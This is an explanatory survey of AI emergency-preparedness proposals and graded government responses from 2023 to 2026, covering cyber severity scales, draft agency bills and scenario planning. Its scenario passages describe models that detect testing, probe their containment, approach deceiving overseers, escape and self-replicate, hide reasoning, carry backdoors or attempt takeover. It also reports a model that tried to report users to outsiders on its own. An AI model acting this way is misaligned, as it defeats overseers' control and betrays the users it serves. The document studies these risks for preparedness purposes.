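# Published proposals for AI emergency preparedness and graded government responses, 2023–2026

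## What an AI emergency plan contains

An AI emergency plan sets out how a government would detect and respond to a sudden, serious danger from artificial intelligence. Governments have long had such plans for pandemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. They have much less in place for AI, and since 2023 think tanks, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed their own plans. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on AI emergencies, notes that the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system becomes dangerously capable.

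Most of the designs concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually rely on the computing power or money used for training. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo to Congress, sets the threshold for mandatory reporting at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A House bill of September 2026 sets its own threshold ten times lower, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

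### Terms

An AI emergency is a time-sensitive threat to national security or public safety that arises from AI and that ordinary procedures are too slow to handle. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "preparedness" to mean a government's ability to spot such threats and get ready for them, even when nobody knows exactly what form they will take. The definition of an emergency excludes harms that ordinary procedures have time to address, even when they do great harm. For example, a regulator has months to investigate a hiring program that turns away qualified applicants, but not a model that is copying itself onto outside servers.

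A trigger is the observation or finding that starts the response, such as a test result, a theft or a number of deaths. A rung is one step in a graded series of responses, which can run from closer monitoring to forced shutdown. Rungs let officials take less disruptive measures on weak evidence and hold back the more disruptive ones until the evidence is strong.

A standing duty, such as reporting incidents or keeping a working means of shutting a model down, applies at all times. A government may use an emergency power only after someone has declared or found an emergency. The most forceful of these powers in the plans is the halt order, a binding order to slow, suspend or shut down a model's training or use. One law can include both a standing duty and an emergency power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch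 Bill* (2026), companies would always have to keep a shutdown capability, and the government could order them to use it after an incident.

Legislators have so far made more progress in imposing duties on companies than in giving officials powers to respond. California, New York and the European Union all require companies to report AI incidents. But "reporting is not response", as the Future Society puts it, because an official who receives an alarming report still needs a procedure and the authority to follow it.

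### The American agencies

The proposals repeatedly mention five US bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models for the government and is not a regulator. Its parent, the Department of Commerce, also administers export controls on sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The Department of Homeland Security's responsibilities include counterterrorism, disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organizations protect their systems after an attack and maintains the national plan for cyber incidents. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, monitors foreign cyber threats around the clock and gives other agencies technical help on request.

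### A graded system already in use

The US graded response system for cyberattacks, in place since 2016, shows how the terms fit together in practice. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive known as PPD-41, divides the work among federal agencies. The accompanying severity scale appears in CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* and runs from 0 to 5. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* assign colours to the levels.

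| Level | Meaning | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Routine watch and warning only |
| 1, Low (green) | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | The affected organization, alone or with routine help |
| 2, Medium (yellow) | May affect one or more of these | The affected organization with routine help; in a 2024 draft update, some federal coordination may begin |
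| 3, High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them | Homeland Security, Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lead a joint federal response |
| 4, Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | The same three leads |
| 5, Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, to the stability of the national government or to American lives | The same three leads; the level matches the top activation level for physical disasters |

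An incident rated level 3 or higher counts as "significant", and the federal government may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team of agencies for that incident. Homeland Security leads the work of helping victims protect their systems, the Justice Department pursues the attackers through the FBI, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The Cyber Response Group, a standing group that the White House convenes, sets overall policy for the response.

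Officials decide an incident's severity level, and no number of victims or amount of money raises it automatically. Under the 2016 plan, three federal cyber centers consult one another and make a joint assessment. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide by consensus and the National Security Council settles disagreements. CISA calculates a numerical score for the incidents that agencies report, but the draft describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion.

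In the terms above, the trigger is the agencies' joint finding that an incident has reached a certain level, and each level is a rung. The 2016 plan also gives federal agencies a standing duty to notify Homeland Security within one hour of confirming that an incident has compromised one of their information systems. A separate law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a small emergency power to declare a significant incident, which opens a special fund when other resources are likely to fall short. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

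The scale does not include a halt order. PPD-41 leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. Private companies join the coordination group voluntarily, and federal technicians generally need a company's consent before they help on site. A higher level brings more senior attention and closer coordination, but almost no new authority over private companies. Anyone who proposes copying the scale for AI has to decide whether existing powers are enough for an AI emergency.

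A second difficulty is that the scale grades incidents, meaning events on a computer network that cause harm or are about to. It has no level for a new model that has harmed no one but is far better than its predecessor at breaking into computers, according to its developer's own tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposed its early-warning system to cover this gap. In the memo's example, a company finds during development that a model can discover and exploit software flaws by itself. The company reports this to a government office, which alerts CISA, and CISA arranges for the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure so that the operators can patch them before anyone is harmed.

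The scale's future is uncertain. The 2024 update was a draft that did not represent the government's final position. PYMNTS, citing the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, later reported that the Trump administration planned to review PPD-41 and might revise it.

### The dangers the plans address

Three threats recur in these proposals. The first is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The second is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. The third is misuse, in which people get a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, perhaps by getting around its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, deception, and political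 manipulation.

These dangers call for different first responses, which is one reason a plan needs more than an off switch. If a system is escaping its developer's control, the obvious first step is to stop it, if the developer still can. If a foreign government has stolen the weights, ordering the developer to halt does nothing about the stolen copy, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft could significantly weaken any later response. If people are misusing a model, the company may be able to restrict access or repair its safeguards without cutting off other users.

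A concern about speed underlies all three. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code and test better AI systems, could accelerate itself, because a better model does faster research, which yields a better model sooner. The feared result is rapid capability gain, meaning AI ability that improves much faster than the recent trend. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, one generation of models speeds up a company's research two to three times and the next speeds it up ten times, while methods for controlling the models lag behind. They invented those multipliers for an exercise and acknowledge that researchers disagree about the assumptions. Reporting deadlines matter more at such speeds, because 15 days of research at ten times the ordinary pace would equal about five months of ordinary research. In November 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا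 تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies"), described a California state report that recommends cutting the deadline for reporting dangerous incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours where a catastrophe is imminent. The report also recommends that companies disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research and that the state be able to restrict it. Such a restriction would be a form of pacing, the deliberate limiting of the speed of automated AI research.

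### Chronology, 2023–2026

The main proposals and measures, most of them American, came in this order:

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department.
- March 2024: Gladstone AI, a company working under a State Department contract, publishes a plan for a federal AI agency with emergency powers.
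- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, publishes a model bill for such an agency.
- 2024: The Federation of American Scientists proposes its early-warning system, while the Biden order is still in force.
- July 2024: Wasil and colleagues publish their study of federal preparedness.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*, on deterrence between states.
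- 2025: The research institute RAND publishes a report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents.
- July 2025: The White House AI Action Plan calls for federal AI incident response.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which includes incident reporting for frontier developers.
- July 23, 2026: Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face.
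- September 23–24, 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- Late September 2026: Leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- October 4, 2026: President Trump sets up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.
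- November 2026: Governor Gavin Newsom presents the California report, which recommends emergency powers to halt frontier models.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to send recommendations to the president. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force's head, Jay Clayton, has made incident reporting and response a central priority.

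### Five questions to ask of any plan

The documents on that list range from a memo to a statute, and five questions make them comparable.

1. What is the trigger? A plan that waits for harm will start late, while a plan that acts on test results depends on tests that may be wrong. It also matters who makes the finding, since the developer usually knows first.
2. What are the rungs? The cyber scale has six levels, each with a written meaning. A plan also needs a way back down, such as the 120-day limit on a cyber declaration; without one, a temporary measure can become permanent.
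3. Which agency acts? The cyber system splits the lead among three departments. The Federation of American Scientists would give each type of threat its own lead agency and pass the gravest cases up to the president. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.
4. What legal power does it use? Some plans rely on laws already in force. The reporting rule in the Biden order rested on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that a new administration or a court could undo it. Other plans need new legislation. Under President Trump, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, so a plan built on licences would need either a change of policy or an act of Congress.
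5. How did policymakers receive it? Introducing a bill is easy, and few bills pass. In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, four months after its introduction, though Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year and was about to join the House Democratic leadership.

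## Two 2024 blueprints for a federal AI agency with emergency powers

In early 2024, two organizations published designs for a federal AI regulator, both named the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA). Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI safety, included the agency in a strategy for the whole US government. The Center for AI Policy drafted a bill to create its version. Gladstone's plan has more detail on how officials would detect a coming emergency, and the Center's bill has more on how they could respond.

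### Gladstone's "Defense in Depth"

The State Department commissioned the plan in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, from a firm of four people founded the year before. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, propose measures against two dangers: the use of AI as a weapon, and developers losing control of their own systems. The title is a military term for overlapping safeguards, any one of which can fail without leaving the country unprotected. The plan has five "lines of effort":

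- **Interim safeguards.** Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose temporary safety rules on developers, form a task force to oversee those rules and control exports of advanced AI hardware and other parts of the supply chain.
- **Preparedness.** Agencies would train officials, build a warning framework and write contingency plans.
- **Research.** The government would fund work on AI safety and develop technical standards.
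- **Law.** Congress would create FAISA, with power to write rules and license AI development, and would pass a law on civil and criminal liability.
- **International agreements.** The United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

Harris and colleagues chose this order so that export controls and temporary rules would stabilize the field while the government built the expertise that a permanent regulator needs. But emergency powers belong to the fourth line of effort, which depends on Congress. If an emergency came during the interim years, officials might have warning signs and contingency plans but no new authority to act on them.

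The warning part borrows from military intelligence, where analysts agree in advance on observable signs that an attack may be coming. Harris and colleagues call for this kind of framework for advanced AI incidents, along with scenario-based contingency plans. The planners' work would also inform regulation through a measure that Gladstone calls the breakout timeline.

A breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best. Arms-control analysts use "breakout" for the time a state needs to make enough material for a nuclear weapon. Contingency planners would decide how much notice the government needs, and regulators would set their thresholds to guarantee at least that much. In Gladstone's example regime, a developer would need 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions, to train an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the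 time.

A computing cluster that performs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second would need roughly 18 months (about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds) to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who wanted an 18-month margin would therefore keep unsupervised clusters below that speed. If researchers then found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, the same cluster would finish in under two months. This is why Gladstone specifies worst-case assumptions and expects regulators to keep updating their thresholds.

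A limit of this kind measures time and indicates little about how dangerous a particular model is. It gives the government notice of a newcomer who starts from nothing, but not of someone who steals a model's weights and can skip the training. It also doesn't help when a licensed developer's own model improves much faster than expected. Harris and colleagues take theft seriously and rely on other layers of the plan to prevent it.

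The plan's executive summary mentions emergency powers in one clause, as something the new liability law "could include". The powers would apply to "dangerous and fast-moving AI-related incidents which could cause irreversible national security harms". Speed and irreversibility are sensible tests because they identify the cases where waiting for a court or Congress would do the most harm. The clause does not specify who would hold the powers, what the holder could order, or when the powers would lapse.

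### What Gladstone's evidence can support

Gladstone based its case mainly on conversations with more than 200 people over thirteen months, including officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of large cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. VentureBeat reports that some were executives at those companies and that the work began in October 2022, a month earlier than GZERO Media reports.

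Interviews like these are good evidence of what insiders believe and of how well companies guard their models, which outsiders can rarely observe, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. People who agree to talk to an AI safety firm may worry more than their colleagues do, and nobody outside Gladstone can check an informal conversation. Of the executive summary's fourteen references, one is a research paper, two cite Gladstone's own earlier survey, and the rest are press reports or statements by AI companies and their leaders. The argument relies heavily on the companies' own forecasts of human-level AI by 2030, and companies that are raising money have a reason to make such forecasts.

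Harris and colleagues concede much of this, describing the timing and degree of the risk as highly uncertain and asking specialists to vet recommendations that may be flawed. But they argue that severe and irreversible harm justifies a wide margin of safety even when the odds are unclear. That is a good case for the warning framework and the contingency plans, which would be a minor burden if the danger turns out to be small. Licensing and limits on computing would be a heavy burden either way, so they need better evidence than 200 conversations can provide.

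### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act is a model bill, which the Center for AI Policy drafted in the hope that legislators would adopt it. The Center's web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated March 11, the day Gladstone's plan became public, presents the bill as the counterpart of that plan's fourth line of effort. The Center praised the plan there without endorsing every suggestion in it. The Center's *Release* (2024) formally announced the bill on April 9.

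*RTFB*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, goes through the bill section by section. The bill bases a developer's obligations first on computing power. A model whose final training run uses fewer than 10²⁴ operations starts in Tier 1, "low-concern", and its developer has no obligations to the government. At 10²⁴ operations a model enters Tier 2, "medium-concern". That threshold is a hundredth of the Federation of American Scientists' reporting threshold and a tenth of the one in the House bill of September 2026.

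A developer whose model falls in Tier 2, based on computing power, must register its training plan in advance, giving the location, the maximum computing power and the model's benchmark scores. As thezvi points out, it is odd to ask for benchmark scores before training starts. The developer must then test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark, it becomes "high-concern", and the developer must report the result and stop training.

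Tier 3, "high-concern", would cover any model with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and any model at or very near the frontier. A developer at this level would need separate permits for its hardware, its training run, its possession of the weights and its release of the model. Each permit would cover one system, and a substantial change would require a new application. The agency would pick three judges at random to decide each application within 60 days. The developer could then go to an appeal board, and then to the courts.

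Two of the criteria for a training permit concern rapid capability gain. Applicants must explain how they expect the model's abilities to develop and have a plan for results that depart from the forecast, including a possible halt in training and a report to the government. An unexpected jump in ability would therefore trigger a response even if the model had done no harm, a case the federal cyber severity scale does not cover. For a release permit, the judges also consider whether the model could itself advance AI capabilities or spread on its own.

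Tier 2's monthly testing interval looks long by comparison. At the tenfold research speed in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, ten months of ordinary progress could happen between two tests.

The bill does not define Tier 4, "extremely high-concern". The agency would have 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set requirements for release. It would consider, for example, whether developers have mathematical proof that a system is safely aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction. thezvi expects that no current system could pass, which would make the tier a ban in practice.

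### The emergency powers in the bill

According to thezvi, the president could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, and an extension would need Congress. During the emergency the government could:

- suspend permits and stop work on frontier models;
- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights and limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium.

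A catch-all clause also allows any other step, consistent with the rest of the law, that the administrator considers necessary against "an imminent major security risk". An official could issue a narrow order, such as requiring a precaution at one company, or a very broad one. The list does not tie each order to a level of danger, so the official would decide how severe the response should be.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, quotes the bill's enforcement clauses in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Guards could remove people from a site and take "full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". The administrator could destroy hardware and software and call on the FBI and federal marshals. The bill would also create a registry of high-performance AI chips. Chilson presents this as an overreach because anyone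 who sold or moved a single chip without the right form would commit a crime. However, the registry would help officials find the hardware they need to secure under a halt order. Someone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would face a felony charge, and thezvi puts the penalty for felonies under the bill at 10 to 25 years in prison.

Chilson and Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, disagree about what the administrator could do without the president. Chilson writes that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, accused Chilson of inflating the figure and replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Both numbers could come from the bill if an order could run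 for six months but needed the president's approval after two, in which case Chilson would be wrong about the administrator's sole authority. Green-Lowe's organization wrote the bill, so he is the better guide to its intent, but he also had a reason to make it sound mild.

On either account, the emergency expires unless someone with more democratic standing renews it, with the president checking the administrator and Congress checking the president. This resembles the 120-day limit on a federal cyber declaration, but the powers are much stronger. A year is a long time for a company under a moratorium, and in thezvi's summary nothing requires the president to end the emergency early if the danger passes.

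The same summary lists no hearing, appeal or compensation for a company that receives an emergency order, though it is short and may omit them. The bill's elaborate appeals process covers ordinary permits. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that the new emergency section in its next draft would include compensation for "innocent parties".

Outside emergencies, the bill makes stricter rules easier to keep than looser ones. A court could weaken a stricter definition or scoring rule only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Chilson calls the rulemaking provisions a one-way ratchet, and on this point the bill's text supports him. Even thezvi, who favors most of the bill, asks that the yearly review remove unnecessary thresholds as well as strengthen weak ones.

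The text of the bill that thezvi reproduces lets an urgent rule take effect without the usual waiting period, but Congress could still strike it down. Chilson's claim that the bill exempts the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules, is therefore too strong. A neighboring clause is harder to defend because it would let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected, as a different rule, after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. thezvi, who had left these sections to Google's Gemini chatbot until Chilson objected, agrees that this clause should be removed.

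### The two designs side by side

| | Gladstone's plan | The Center's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warning signs agreed in advance; for emergency powers, a fast incident that could do irreversible harm to national security | 10²⁴ operations for monthly tests; an 80% benchmark score for a stop; a national security risk for a presidential emergency |
| Rungs | Temporary rules, then licensing, with contingency plans alongside | Registration and testing, then permits, then near-prohibition; separately, emergency orders up to a general moratorium |
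| Who acts | An interagency task force, later FAISA | FAISA's administrator, then the president, then Congress |
| Legal power | Executive action at first, then a new statute | A new statute |
| Reception | A State Department commission without an endorsement | No congressional sponsor at its announcement |

Gladstone limits the computing power used in training, basing the limit on how much notice the government needs. The Center uses a low computing threshold to find models that deserve testing. A threshold that is too low does more harm under Gladstone's plan, where it could forbid or delay a harmless project, than under the Center's, where it brings registration and monthly tests. A threshold that is too high is worse under the Center's plan, because a dangerous model might escape testing altogether.

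The Center's bill also lets officials do more before an emergency. An official who sees a surprising test result can stop a single training run under the ordinary rules, without a presidential declaration. Temporary rules in Gladstone's sequence might allow the same thing, but they would depend on the executive branch's existing authority.

### Reception

The State Department paid for Gladstone's work, but according to a notice on the cover, the plan was produced for the department's review and does not reflect the views of the department or the US government. Gladstone AI later wrote a national security guide for Congress. The firm's press release quotes Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who credits the team with helping to prepare that department's leaders for generative AI before ChatGPT came out. This suggests Gladstone had access to senior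 officials, though the firm chose which praise to include. Congress has not created FAISA, and the agency's licensing role would conflict with current policy under Executive Order 14409.

The Center's bill was more detailed and so drew more detailed criticism. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint, meaning that developers would need the government's permission before they act. Chilson called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. As an example of overreach, he said it would govern even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempts such systems. The text as thezvi describes it falls between these claims, with weather forecasting on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track application of less than two pages.

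Chilson also objected that open-source projects, whose model weights anyone can download, would have to verify and track every user. Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but did not address tracking. thezvi, a supporter, concludes that a high-concern model with open weights would fail most of the release criteria because its developer could neither trace it nor shut it down.

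Two readers sympathetic to the bill, thezvi and Jules Robins, criticized its compute threshold. thezvi thought 10²⁴ operations was too low. Robins pointed to Google research on training that does not need one large stock of specialized chips. If developers could spread a run over many scattered machines, a hardware registry would miss it. thezvi replied that such training would remain inefficient for some time at the scale that matters. Robins also worried that a powerful model built for a narrow purpose could turn out to have broad abilities.

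thezvi consulted a political professional who does not work on AI. This person found the bill well drafted and called it "a very good v1". Their main objection was to creating a new agency, because they thought an existing one could more easily hire staff, enforce the rules and start work quickly. Harris and colleagues had allowed that existing offices could take on some of the functions in their plan.

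The bill had no sponsor in Congress when the Center announced it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It still had none when Chilson wrote for Reason. The Center's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published that July, cites a shortened congressional calendar and a divisive election year, and makes three narrower proposals on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

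In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy proposed a new model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, a much narrower scope than the first bill's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, indirectly conceding to critics who had called that threshold too broad. Independent auditors would check a company's safeguards before a "Frontier AI Administration" granted a release permit. The new bill kept the emergency powers. By July 2026 members of Congress had their own bills with such powers, including one, summarized by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

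## Federal readiness plans built on scenarios and early warning

Congress would have had to create FAISA before anyone could use its powers. Other planners started from existing agencies and asked how officials would learn of an AI emergency, who would take charge, and what they could do in the first few days. The July 2024 study by Wasil and colleagues considers these questions one threat at a time. Other plans cover some of what the study leaves open, such as which office receives a warning, who could staff a response, and which laws officials could use.

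### The scenario method

Scenario analysis helps planners prepare for events that nobody can forecast well. They write a detailed story about a possible crisis and then check whether the government could cope with it. Wasil and colleagues follow five steps:

1. Identify a national security threat from AI.
2. Describe a plausible situation in which it arises, including how careful the developer is and how much officials already know.
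3. Describe how the government could detect the threat.
4. Describe how the government could prevent it or respond.
5. Look for gaps in detection, response and general preparedness.

The scenarios are based on the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research, acquire dangerous abilities and pursue goals of their own, and that developers might fall behind in controlling them. Wasil and colleagues ask readers to accept only that this is plausible. Officials can then start preparing without agreeing on a probability, which is useful because experts disagree so much about AI. A plausible scenario can reveal that nobody in government knows whom to call at an AI company, but it doesn't show how likely officials are to need that contact or how much they should spend on preparing.

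The study has three main scenarios. The first, about loss of control, is the longest. In the second, a fairly cautious company pauses work on a powerful model to develop safeguards. A foreign government then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. In the third, a less cautious company publishes the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, because its tests suggest that the safeguards will hold. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them.

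Wasil and colleagues include a section on how to respond only for the loss-of-control scenario. For stolen or published weights, they propose prevention instead, because nobody can take the weights back. The government could lock down a data center before a theft, move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory, or forbid a company to publish certain weights.

### A model that speeds up research tenfold

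In the first scenario, a company's research runs two to three times faster with one generation of models and, by a preliminary estimate, ten times faster with the next. The earlier model already matches human experts on every software engineering benchmark that existed in 2024.

The company's tests show that the new model can recognize when it is being tested, finds flaws in the software that confines it, and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. It also suggests improvements to its own containment, which the scientists cannot fully check. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause. The executives refuse, arguing that a less careful competitor could build the same thing. Researchers lose track of what thousands of experiments are doing, and within a few days to a few months the system far surpasses the best human scientists.

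A few worried employees would tell the government but don't know whom to contact. National security officials have heard of an "intelligence explosion", another name for rapid capability gain, but give it a lower priority than China and misuse. The story ends with the AI attempting a takeover, for example by releasing engineered pandemics. Wasil and colleagues call this ending quite unlikely, but their planning doesn't depend on it, because they want the government to step in before the acceleration begins.

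They list five ways for officials to find out in time:

- regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five companies;
- government tests of models, though companies decide whether to give access;
- formal company reports, which the Biden order then required;
- whistleblowers;
- public information, including signs that someone is buying AI hardware unusually fast.

On the scenario's timeline, a monthly interview could miss the whole crisis. It would be much more likely to catch the earlier model, when research was already going two to three times faster, because one of the proposed questions is how much AI is speeding up the company's work. An official who treated that answer as a warning would have a full model generation to prepare.

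If officials detect the acceleration, the plan for the first 48 hours is for the government to halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Wasil and colleagues say they are speculating about what would follow. They think the United States would probably nationalize this kind of development and explore a verifiable agreement with China. If an agreement proved impossible, it might restrict China's access to chips and research ideas.

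The plan cites no law that would let officials order the halt, the most urgent step in its response. Wasil and colleagues leave the question of what the government would need to future work, giving as examples the locations of major data centers and the ability to shut one down quickly. They add that the government may need these before the emergency.

They sort the other weaknesses into three kinds. The first is detection. The Biden order required companies to share the results of safety tests but not to run any, so a researcher who noticed the acceleration during ordinary work would not have triggered a duty to report. The second is escalation, or how a warning moves up through the government. A junior official might not know where to send it, and a senior one might not understand it. A model that helps make nerve agents is obviously dangerous, but one that does excellent AI research may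 sound like good news. The third is response, because officials have few plans ready for any of this.

### The recommendations and the missing triggers

Resident inspectors would close most of the detection gap. Wasil and colleagues want to place them at companies whose models matter for national security, similar to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. The inspectors would attend meetings, interview staff and see security-sensitive information. Because they would always be there, they could notice within days a change that a monthly interviewer would hear about too late. They would also be the most intrusive of the proposed sources of information.

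The government could help the worried employees in the scenario by adding AI specialists to a tip line that CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI already runs, and by protecting callers. A new AI emergency preparedness office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president. The plans would include flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers, and regular drills would test them.

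The model for the new office is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19. The pandemic office is part of the Executive Office of the President and advises the president directly, and its duties include drills. Akash Wasil had made the comparison in an earlier article, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review. He noted that it fails in two respects, because scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, and because dangerous biological research may take place only in verified facilities.

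His main complaint in that article was that the Biden order directed agencies to test models without settling what the government should do after a bad result. The longer study only partly addresses this. Wasil and colleagues recommend that officials agree in advance on "red-lines" or "triggers" for activating a plan, but they don't write the triggers. They come closest in a passage on protecting model weights, where they suggest keeping models above some capability threshold, "in particular, models that could automate ML [machine learning] development", in a secure data center with no outside connection. This would be a standing security rule, and they give no test for when a model has reached the threshold.

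The tenfold speed-up works as a trigger in the story, but nobody there proposes it as a rule, and it would be hard to use as one. The estimate comes from the company, whose executives want to carry on. A government would need its own way to measure the speed of research and would have to choose a threshold. A threefold threshold would leave more time to act, but it might also catch companies that simply have good programming tools.

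Wasil and colleagues argue that the government can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is fair for the hotline, drills and flowcharts, which cost companies almost nothing, but it isn't true of the halt or a ban on publishing weights, which companies would be most likely to resist.

### Who reports, who receives and who acts

The Federation of American Scientists focused on getting a company's discovery to an official who can act on it. Its proposed early warning system has three roles. "Finders" notice a dangerous capability. They may be company employees, government testers, contractors who probe models for weaknesses, or independent researchers. A "coordinator" sorts their reports and passes them on. "Defenders" act on them, for example by restricting access to a model, fixing the software it could attack, or tightening export controls.

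The coordinator would be a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already collecting company reports under the Biden order and knew the hardware from its work on export controls. The Federation estimated the initial cost at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports. It also considered placing the office elsewhere, including in what is now CAISI, where companies might speak more freely because CAISI is not a regulator.

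The lead agency for each kind of threat would run a working group of defenders, and what is now CAISI would temporarily lead on any threat that didn't fit a group. Cases that threatened, for example, hundreds or thousands of deaths would go up to the president. The tenfold model would probably go to the group on model autonomy and loss of control.

The Federation describes the system as a "fire alarm", better suited to detecting large, sudden jumps in ability than gradual improvement. Congress could later expand it into continuous monitoring if the evidence justified the expense. The Federation explicitly says that its plan places no restrictions on how companies operate, so the system could deliver the warning in Wasil and colleagues' story but not carry out the halt.

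It does make reporting compulsory for the largest developers, and later evidence supports that choice. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes why companies might share less over time. One reason is that a company that looks for problems and reports them can look worse than one that stays quiet. Anthropic drew criticism after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, and later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models. Another reason is legal risk, which reportedly led a lawyer to advise one frontier developer against working with the government on tests for weapons-related abilities.

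Egan and colleagues nevertheless want the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate. Officials would have difficulty recognizing this, because they cannot easily see what a company withholds. Stronger whistleblower protection, which Egan and colleagues also call for, is therefore essential to the plan, since an employee may be the only person who can show that the voluntary system has failed.

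### Finding people who can respond

Officials who receive a warning still need experts who can examine the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025, concludes that the government has too few of these experts and cannot hire more in time. CAISI had just over 20 staff. Most such experts work at companies, universities and nonprofits.

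The report sets out seven crises that it considers plausible within two to five years:

- A public model works out classified facts about American spy satellites from unclassified sources.
- A military system raises threat alerts on bad data, evades the required human checks and hides its reasoning.
- A foreign government triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid.
- An American intelligence agency's own hacking agent escapes during a test and copies itself across networks.
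- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
- An attacker gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

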